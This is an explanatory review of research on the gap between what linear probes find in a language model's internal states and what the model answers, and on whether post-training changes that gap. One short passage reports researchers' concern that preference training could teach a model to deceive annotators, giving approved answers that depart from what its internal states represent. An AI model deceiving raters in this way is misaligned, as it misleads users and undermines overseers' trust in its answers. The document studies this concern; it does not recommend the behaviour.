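# Whether post-training narrows the gap between what probes find in a language model and what the model answers

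## What are probed knowledge, generated answers and post-training?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. As it processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called internal states. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. These probes are often right when the model's own answer is wrong, and the difference between the two is called the probe-answer gap. Models are first trained on a very large amount of text, which is called pretraining. Post-training is all the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Whether it shrinks the gap matters because most people who use language models use post-trained ones.

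In a small public test, Laubrock (2026, *Represented but misread*) asked six base models, meaning models straight from pretraining, whether sentences were true or false. The test used 748 pairs of sentences, one true and one false in each pair. One true sentence was "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (Bokaro is in India). Two of the models, OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B (7 and 8 billion adjustable parameters), answered "False" to nearly everything. Yet a probe, a very simple classifier applied to a model's internal states, separated the true sentences from the false ones perfectly in both models. Their internal states held information that their answers did not reflect until supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training, largely corrected the answers.

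### How a model produces an answer

The model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, that means 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at every position in the prompt. Each layer takes the vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back on:

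new state = old state + what the layer computed

An internal state is the vector at one position after one layer. The attention heads in each layer bring in information only from earlier positions, so the state at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

The model's answer comes only from the state at the last position of the prompt. After the final layer, the model converts this state into next-token probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends in "Answer:" and "False" gets more probability than "True", the model's answer is "False". For a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

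A model's answer to a true-or-false question can be measured without generating text. Laubrock computed log P("True") − log P("False") and averaged it over both orders in which the prompt can name the two options. The sign gives the answer, and the size gives the strength of the preference. This makes the answer much easier to compare with a probe's output, which is also a graded score.

The readout is the computation that turns information in the model's internal states into an answer. It can fail because information the model computes about a sentence at that sentence's tokens never reaches the last position, or because the information gets there but doesn't shift the probabilities of "True" and "False" in the right direction. In the Bokaro test, the probe used the state at the last position, two thirds of the way up the network, so the information had reached the position where the answer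 forms but did not determine the answer.

### How researchers train and test a probe

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier gets. It multiplies each number in the internal state x by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

p(true) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the squeezing function. To train the probe, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each one through the model, and stores the state at one layer and position. An algorithm then adjusts w and b to make p high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The language model's own weights do not change.

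A probe may have thousands of weights but only a few hundred training statements, so it can partly memorise its training labels, even random ones. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested this by randomly scrambling the labels. Its classifier, a small neural network and so somewhat more flexible than a linear probe, still reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. Accuracy on the training statements therefore means little, and researchers score probes on statements not used in training.

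Researchers have to judge how much data to hold out when they test a probe. Laubrock kept both sentences of a pair on the same side of the split, so that no probe was tested on a sentence whose partner it had been trained on. Azaria and Mitchell were stricter. They used six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested on a topic left out of the training data. A probe that passes this test cannot be relying on the vocabulary of one subject.

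### What the stages of post-training reward

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, some of it incorrect. The resulting base model continues the text it is given. It may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers assemble example conversations and train the model to give the example answers a higher probability, token by token. This favours copying the example over giving a correct answer in different words, and if the example contains an error, the training pushes the model towards that error.

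In preference training, people, or sometimes another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts these choices, and then train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model towards answers the judges prefer, so correctness affects training only as far as the judges notice it.

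Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge to score the model's answers. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, and a script compares its final answer with the known solution. This rewards correctness, but only on tasks where a program can check the answer.

None of these stages directly rewards agreement between a model's answer and its internal states, so if post-training narrows the gap, it does so as a side effect.

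### Why released checkpoints make the question testable

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. Many developers release at most two, the base model and the finished assistant. Comparing them can show that the gap changed, but not whether imitation, preferences or automatic checking changed it.

A few open model families release checkpoints from several stages of post-training. For OLMo 2 7B, anyone can download the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of RLVR. Apertus 1.5 8B goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a last alignment stage, in that order. OLMo 3 7B has three separate lines of post-training: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. Researchers can use the third line to study what reinforcement learning does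 without imitation before it. They can also give every checkpoint the same statements, worded identically, and measure both the probe and the answer each time.

The developers of these families also disclose their training data, so researchers can check what a model was trained on at each stage. For example, Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true.

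Much of the direct evidence on this question comes from 2026 preprints about open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably far larger, and their developers generally do not let outsiders read the models' internal states.

### Where the question came from

The gap became a research topic in 2022 and 2023, and at first post-training was not the focus. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that needed no labels. For each yes-no question they ran the model on two versions, one that ended in "Yes" and one that ended in "No", and looked for a direction in the internal states that assigned the versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. They chose the direction that made this quantity small:

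(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, and the left-hand term penalises the probe when they do not. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would satisfy that term, so the right-hand term rules out such a probe.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this label-free probe reached 71.2% accuracy. That was a modest four points above the models' own answers, which reached 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one option. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A test with misleading prompts gave a more striking result for one model, UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues opened the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, most models' accuracy held up, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The label-free probe on UnifiedQA held steady, at 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them.

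Their results also gave an early hint that further training narrows the gap, although they were not looking for one. The labelled probe beat the answers of T5, a model from Google, by about 26 percentage points. It beat UnifiedQA, which is T5 with more training on question answering, by about 9 points, and had no lead over T0, another descendant of T5. However, T0 had trained on nine of the ten datasets in the test, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would answer new questions.

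Azaria and Mitchell found a larger lead with labelled data. On OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta, their classifier averaged 71% on unseen topics at its best layer, while the model itself, given a few solved examples, managed about 54%, barely better than guessing. On Llama 2 7B the classifier reached 83%. They also explained how a model can generate a false statement even when its internal states represent the statement as false. A model selects each token before it has computed the rest. Few true endings remain once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 continued incorrectly with "dwarf planet in our solar system". Probability can also be split across many correct phrasings, so that a single incorrect phrasing is the most likely.

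In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) reported the first well-known figure for the size of the gap, a 40% difference between the accuracy of probes and that of the model's generated answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions, and trained a separate probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since a probe only has to sort ready-made answers into true and false, where guessing gets half of them right, while the model has to write its own answer.

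Li and colleagues then shifted the model's internal states, as it wrote, along the directions that probing had identified. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The 2023 result gave some reason to doubt that fine-tuning alone closes the gap, at least when it is as light as Alpaca's.

Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to recognise which of the model's own answers were correct. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inside-Out* that earlier studies had only hinted at hidden knowledge. Their formal definition of the term requires an internal scoring method to rank answers better than any method that uses output probabilities alone.

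### Two expectations about post-training

Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment, and assembled 1,000 to test this.

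The hypothesis gives reason to expect that post-training will narrow the gap. Suppose the Apertus base model answers "False" about Bokaro because it has never learned what kind of response a true-or-false question calls for. A modest amount of fine-tuning should teach it that, and its answer should then match what the probe finds. This relies on a broad reading of "format", though. If format means little more than tone and length, the hypothesis is equally compatible with an unchanged gap.

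*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions, and that supporters of the hypothesis rely on different kinds of evidence. Some cite how few examples a model needs, others how few parameters have to change, and others what a good prompt can do without training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such findings show only that superficial methods can achieve alignment to a certain degree, which leaves open how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

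The opposing worry, that post-training could widen the gap, is older than the hypothesis. Burns and colleagues warned that a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may output errors that the raters cannot detect. Li and colleagues similarly argued that RLHF trains a model to please an annotator, and that some form of deception could turn out to be the best way to do that. In that case, the model's internal states would still separate true from false while its answers shifted towards whatever earns approval.

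Both views can accept that post-training leaves the model's internal states mostly unchanged. They disagree about how it changes the answers, and which view is right may well depend on the question. Raters can check on a map where Bokaro is, so they will mark a wrong answer down. But they may approve of a wrong answer when they share a misconception or cannot follow a technical argument. The same round of preference training could therefore narrow the gap on geography and widen it on popular myths.

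## How large is the gap when a post-trained model answers factual questions?

Gekhman and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of the gap on factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a bus. They tested three post-trained models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct. On average, a probe was 40% better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones than the best score they could get from the models' output probabilities. That figure depends a good deal on how they scored the answers and which output score they compared with the probe.

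### Scoring a ranking instead of a single answer

Researchers usually test whether a model knows a fact by asking it once and grading the answer. Gekhman and colleagues thought this too crude because the answer can change with the wording of the question or the procedure for picking tokens, and a model that answers "NYC" might still rate "New York City" as wrong. They instead scored every candidate answer and checked whether the correct ones scored higher than the incorrect ones.

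Take one question q. Let A be the set of its correct answers, in every wording, and W the set of plausible incorrect ones. A scoring method S gives each answer a number, and K is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that S puts in the right order:

K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|), with a from A and w from W

A tie counts as a failure. K is 1 when every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages K over every way of phrasing the question, but the experiment used a single phrasing because it already required a lot of computation.

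The strict version, K*, is 1 if K equals 1 and 0 otherwise. One misranked pair makes it 0, and one labelling mistake can too, so Gekhman and colleagues treat K as their main measure.

K is closely related to the AUC, a standard measure for classifiers that gives the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Researchers usually compute the AUC over a whole dataset at once. A scoring method can then get a high AUC just by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions, since those answers are more often correct. K compares an answer only with other answers to the same question, so scoring easy questions higher does not raise K.

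The definition of hidden knowledge follows from K. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K of an internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

External scores use only output probabilities, while internal ones may also use the internal states. Δ is a margin that excludes chance differences. In practice, Gekhman and colleagues required a difference significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. The definition is demanding because it covers "any" external score, and nobody can try them all. They tried three, so a fourth that did much better would weaken their evidence.

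### Three external scores and one probe

The most direct external score is the probability that the model would generate the answer. It multiplies the probabilities of the answer's n tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

P(a | q) is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so long answers tend to score low whether or not they are right. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the n-th root, P(a | q)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in the answer. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

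To compute P(True), a researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of "True". Gekhman and colleagues instead asked for the letter A for correct or B for incorrect, and divided the probability of A by the total probability of A and B. P(True) is still an external score because it uses only output probabilities. But it measures whether the model can check a proposed answer, while the other two scores measure whether it would produce the answer itself.

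The internal score is the output of a linear probe. The probe's input is the model's internal state after it processes the question and a candidate answer, formatted as if the model had just written that answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 2,000 questions and kept the probe that did best on about 200 other questions.

The probe was trained only on questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable next token. That answer became the correct example. The incorrect example was a wrong answer sampled at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. If the training set had instead included whatever the model generated, labelled as correct or incorrect, the correct examples would have come mostly from questions the model could answer and the incorrect ones from questions it couldn't. A probe might then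 have learned to tell those two kinds of question apart, which doesn't help it rank several answers to one question. The filter is imperfect, since a correct greedy answer can be a lucky guess.

### A worked example: the Volvo B58

One of the test questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The question includes the company's name, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidate list had two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The table shows each answer's scores, then the number of incorrect answers that each correct one outscores.

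| | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs won by "Volvo Buses" | | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
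| Pairs won by "Volvo" | | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Plain answer probability ranks the correct answer "Volvo" above "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but below "BMW". It ranks "Volvo Buses", the other correct answer, last of the six, so K is 3/8. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three of the four wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. It also ranks "Volvo" above two wrong answers, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

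The probe's highest score is only 0.465, so used as a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected every answer on the list, including both correct ones. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores. The list of candidates also needs to be long. With only "Volvo" and "BMW engines" on it, all four methods would have ranked them correctly and the probe would have had no lead.

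### How the researchers built the test

The test had about 1,700 questions for each model, drawn from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the public database Wikidata into questions. They covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. A capital would be easier to guess than a spouse, because there are only about 200 capitals.

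For each question, they generated one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. The incorrect candidates were therefore the model's own mistakes, such as "BMW", which are harder to rank than random company names. For 64% of the questions, they added the dataset's reference answer by hand because it was missing from the samples.

A separate model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, compared every candidate with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels themselves and estimated the judge's accuracy at over 99%. A simple text match would have missed most of the correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. The researchers also dropped the roughly 8% of questions where every sampled answer was correct, since computing K requires at least one incorrect answer.

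The questions cover obscure facts. With greedy decoding, the models answered only 21% correctly on average, so the results may not carry over to facts that models usually get right.

### How large the gap was

In all 12 combinations of the three models and four relations, the probe's average K was higher than that of the best external score, and the difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K*.

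The 40% is a relative gap, calculated as the probe's K minus the best external K, divided by the best external K. A rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% gap. The gap varies widely between models, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, and the 40% average implies roughly 49% for Mistral. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that differences in training data, training methods or architecture may explain the variation, but they did not test any of these.

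P(True) was the best external score in every combination, so the 40% figure compares the probe with the models' ability to check answers. The probe's lead over the two scores based on generating an answer was larger. The difference between checking and generating matters most for Llama, whose gap is small largely because its P(True) is good. When Llama is shown the right answer and asked whether it is correct, its output probabilities reflect much of what is missing from its own answers.

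### Correct answers that the model never generated

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers also added the reference answer to the list of candidates. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored it above every incorrect candidate, although the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count, which gives 7.2%, includes only questions where no sample was correct in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and the probe's K* was 1.

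Luck could explain some of these cases when the list is short. With four wrong candidates, a random score would rank a single correct answer first one time in five. But most lists were probably much longer. The questions about spouses had about 311,000 incorrect candidates across the three models, or more than 200 per question.

In every training pair, the correct answer was the model's own greedy choice, so the probe might have learned only to recognise answers that the model is likely to give. The never-generated answers also provide some evidence against this. Such a probe would have ranked them at or near the bottom, because the model gives them hardly any probability.

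However, "never generated" here means never generated with one particular prompt. Gekhman and colleagues did not try to optimise their instruction, which asked for only the name, and they acknowledge that a better one might have produced significantly better results. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who include three of the same researchers, suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the right prompt or context can bring out. Similarly, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers a simple factual question brought out correct answers that were otherwise effectively unreachable.

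Calderon and colleagues also give a rough idea of what happens in much larger models. They used no probes, so they could include commercial models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in the context of the original Wikipedia passage, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions (which band first played at a certain club, and where that band first played). On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. This makes it unlikely that the shortfall is limited to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although the study did not measure a probe-answer gap and its four-question rule is strict.

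### What the probe adds in practice

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that even when a model outputs a wrong answer, the correct one is often among its high-probability candidates. In such cases, choosing among the candidates in a better way could fix the answer.

From the 1,000 samples for each question, Gekhman and colleagues selected the one that the probe scored highest. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

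| Method of choosing | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

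The probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms, which is a modest gain for 1,000 samples per question. Average accuracy rises to 32.0% when the reference answer is added to the list of candidates. This requires already having the answer, so it isn't a usable method, but it shows how much accuracy the models lose because the right answer never appears among their samples.

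Surprisingly, Gemma has the largest relative gap in K but gains the least accuracy from the probe, while Llama has the smallest gap and gains more than three times as many points. The gap in K compares the probe with P(True) across all pairs of answers, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the top-ranked answer is correct. A probe can order most pairs correctly and still rank a wrong answer first, so a relative gap of 57% does not mean that a better readout would make Gemma's answers 57% more accurate.

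### Does the gap hold up?

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication that uses K. Other measures give broadly similar results. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *LUMOS* (2026) examined OLMo 2, whose training data is public. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, it found a gap between internal and expressed knowledge only for facts that the model had seen in training. This is what one would expect if internal measures detect facts stored during training. The gap also narrowed as the models got larger.

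Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output probabilities. Their main example is Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model that answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises, although half of the conclusions did not. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but comparing the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" gave 0.887. The model always favoured "YES", but its preference was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over this comparison shrank to 0.008.

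This does not explain the 40% gap. A general preference for "YES" raises the score of every answer without changing their order, so it has no effect on K. Gekhman and colleagues had also already compared the probe with P(True), which is close to the baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the probe did better. The two studies may differ because recalling an obscure record label is not much like checking a logical conclusion stated in the prompt.

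Another of their objections is harder to dismiss. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Gekhman and colleagues worked with short names, which have fewer visible features that could reveal whether an answer is correct. Even so, a reference answer from Wikidata could differ in form from what a model would write, and none of the three external scores tests for that.

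Another problem is that a probe may detect how hard a question is, though K has some protection against this. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that probes on one model's states could predict fairly well whether a different model would answer correctly, because models tend to fail on the same questions. K ranks answers to the same question, so difficulty alone cannot raise it.

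### What the result leaves open about post-training

Gekhman and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models because those are the ones people use, so their 40% gap was measured after post-training. The gap in the base models may have been larger, smaller or about the same, so the figure does not show whether post-training narrowed it. Comparing Gemma with Llama cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because their pretraining also differs.

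No one appears to have published results from running the method on both the base and post-trained versions of one model. The method would need some adjustment for that comparison. The incorrect candidates come from the model's own samples, so the two versions would face different wrong answers unless the researcher pooled them. A base model might also score badly on P(True) just because it does not treat the prompt as a request for one of two letters, which would make its gap look larger than it is.

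The studies that do compare base and post-trained versions measure something other than answers to factual questions. Laubrock tested judgments of given statements, which is closer to P(True) than to answering a question. Villuri and colleagues briefly checked two base models on their logic task. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B already answered "YES" to nearly everything, and the base 4-billion-parameter model was right 91.4% of the time, against 93.2% after post-training. They concluded that post-training had neither caused nor removed the bias.

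In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) come closer to measuring the answers a model never generates. They repeatedly asked base and instruction-tuned models for the areas of 100 places and measured the share of places for which at least one sample was within 5% of the correct figure. For Gemma 3 27B this share fell from 95% in the base model to 69% in the tuned one, and for Gemma 3 12B from 84% to 47%. The drop was much smaller for Gemma 2 27B (82% to 77%) and Mistral Nemo (90% to 87%), so it seems to depend on the particular tuning run. The tuned Gemma 3 27B also did worse when both versions completed the same kind of unfinished sentence, so the chat format was not the cause. Its most frequent answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the base model.

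Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned model forgot facts it had learned, but samples alone cannot establish that. Gekhman and colleagues found answers that a probe ranked first even though they never appeared in 1,000 samples. The areas missing from Gemma 3's answers may likewise still be in its internal states, in which case instruction tuning widened the gap on these questions. Khalil and Mourad did not train a probe, so their data fit this explanation as well as forgetting.

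## What does a probe's lead over the answer show, and how is it compared across training?

A probe on Gemma 3's internal states could help decide whether instruction tuning erased the areas that Khalil and Mourad asked about or only kept them out of the answers. But even if the probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, that does not prove the model knew the answer and failed to give it. The scores from which the model chose its answer may contain the same information, or the probe may have learned something that merely tends to accompany correct answers. Comparing two checkpoints is harder still, because training can change the probe's score, the answers and the way the model reacts to the prompt all at once.

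### Wrong answers from informative scores

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Suppose the correct answer Z is equally often 0 or 1, and the model's last internal state contains Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, then picks the answer with the higher score.

| Correct answer Z | Score of answer 0 | Score of answer 1 | Model's answer |
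|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the internal state is right every time. But anyone who sees the scores can also work out Z, because the score of answer 1 is −1 for one value of Z and −2 for the other. The information is lost only when the model picks the answer with the higher score.

The general version uses entropy, written H, which measures how much uncertainty about Z remains for a perfect decoder. Let R be the final internal state, S the list of answer scores and Ẑ the answer the model picks. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and neither step can add information about Z:

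H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Comparing a probe with the model's chosen answer does not show where information was lost. To find out whether the scores lack information that the internal state contains, a researcher has to compare the two.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia 1.4B, a base model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Each prompt paired each of six entities with a task, added some filler words, and then asked for one entity's task. The researchers trained one decoder on the model's final internal states and another on the model's scores for 25 candidate tasks. On prompts where the model's first choice was wrong, they compared the decoders' log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a decoder gives the correct task.

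At the last checkpoint, the test detected no advantage for the internal states over the scores. The score decoder's loss minus the state decoder's loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. A clearly positive difference would have meant that the states contained information the scores had lost.

This is weak evidence that there was no advantage. The decoders had only 20 training examples per task, and the test used one model seed and one wording that the decoders had not seen in training. On the model's errors, the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, while guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give 16.7%. In another experiment on the same checkpoint, a probe recovered the right task on 95.3% of the model's errors, so the state decoder was probably missing a lot. The result at an early checkpoint is further evidence of this, since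 the difference there was −1.811, strongly in favour of the scores. Perfect decoders could not produce that result, because the model computes the scores from the state.

The test also covers only the last step of the readout. By the end of Pythia's pretraining, a probe at the best layer was about 32 percentage points more accurate than a probe at the final layer, so some of what a probe finds in the middle of the network may be much harder to extract at the final layer.

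Ravulapalli and Chadha got a clearer result on six models that had to track a variable's value through a Python program. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values in the prompt would. But the probe did not do better than the model's own scores in any of the six.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Qwen3 0.6B, which answered "YES" to all 1,200 logic questions, is a real case much like the counterexample. Villuri and colleagues subtracted its score for "NO" from its score for "YES". The model answers "NO" when this difference falls below zero. The difference was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero and never came close to zero.

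Moving the switching point by a single number, fitted on different logical structures from the ones tested, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt worked about equally well, and for much the same reason. It brought the average difference to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Supervised fine-tuning also shows a model examples of good answers, so it could plausibly correct a misplaced threshold in the same way.

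Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe with the scores whenever a model's answers look no better than chance.

| Probe | Answer scores | Likely problem | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates well | Separate well | Threshold in the wrong place | A new threshold or a few examples |
| Separates well | Near chance | The readout misses the information | A method that uses the internal states |
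| Near chance | Near chance | No sign of the information | Neither |

A model can fall between these cases. For Qwen3 0.6B, the threshold caused most of the problem, but the probe kept a small lead over the scores.

### What else a probe can detect

A probe learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data, which need not be truth. Villuri and colleagues compared probes with ten visible text features. They first labelled the models' written conclusions by counting matching keywords, and the features reached an AUC of 0.870 in a transfer test, against 0.856 for the probes. They then had two large language models judge whether the conclusions were correct, which cut the share labelled correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these labels, the text features scored 0.947 on the 4-billion-parameter model, against 0.818 for the probes. The keyword labels had partly measured the form of the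 text, so any signal related to form could be mistaken for knowledge of what was correct. The probes may have detected more than form, but this experiment could not show it.

Asking for a one-word verdict avoids this problem, since the length and format of "YES" and "NO" don't reveal which is correct. But the wording of the conclusion the model has to judge can still reveal the right verdict. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, so that nobody could work out what followed, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Many of the false conclusions were negated versions of true ones, and a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. When the false conclusion instead swapped the roles of the things it mentioned, the probe's AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. On those items, the internal states must reflect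 something the model computed from the premises.

They also built a task with no such clues. An ant walks across a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement about where it ends up is true. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other walk, so a probe given only the stated position scores 0.5. A probe on Qwen3 0.6B had a clear lead over the model's scores only on the shorter walks, which the model could partly solve. On walks of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the model's scores reached 0.587. On walks of four to six moves, the probe reached 0.581 and the model's scores reached 0.538.

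Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about a subject from pretraining, not whether what it recalls is true. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong but strongly associated with Obama. For the obscure Brenda Johnston, it might just guess "Portland". The researchers expected the "Chicago" error to look much like a correct answer inside the model, and the "Portland" error to look different.

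To test this, the researchers gave 12,293 unfinished sentences to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from passing information from the subject's name to later positions and measured how far its output probabilities shifted. They counted the error as associated with the subject if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

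| Llama 3 8B: AUC for separating errors from correct answers | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on internal states | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Mistral's results were similar, with its best probe scoring 0.92 and 0.63. A probe trained on a typical mixture of errors can therefore score well mainly because most of those errors are guesses about little-known subjects.

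The contrast arises partly because Cheang and colleagues chose associated errors that depended on the subject as much as correct answers do, so some similarity was to be expected. An AUC of 0.69 is also still well above chance. Their probes were applied to the prompt before the model had answered, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' probe compared several answers to one question after the model had processed each of them. In the Volvo B58 example, that probe ranked both correct answers above "BMW". One example proves little, but a probe that tracked only the strength of an association would have been unlikely to produce this ranking.

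Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had produced errors of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors. Fine-tuning seems to work best when the model's internal states already separate the cases it should treat differently.

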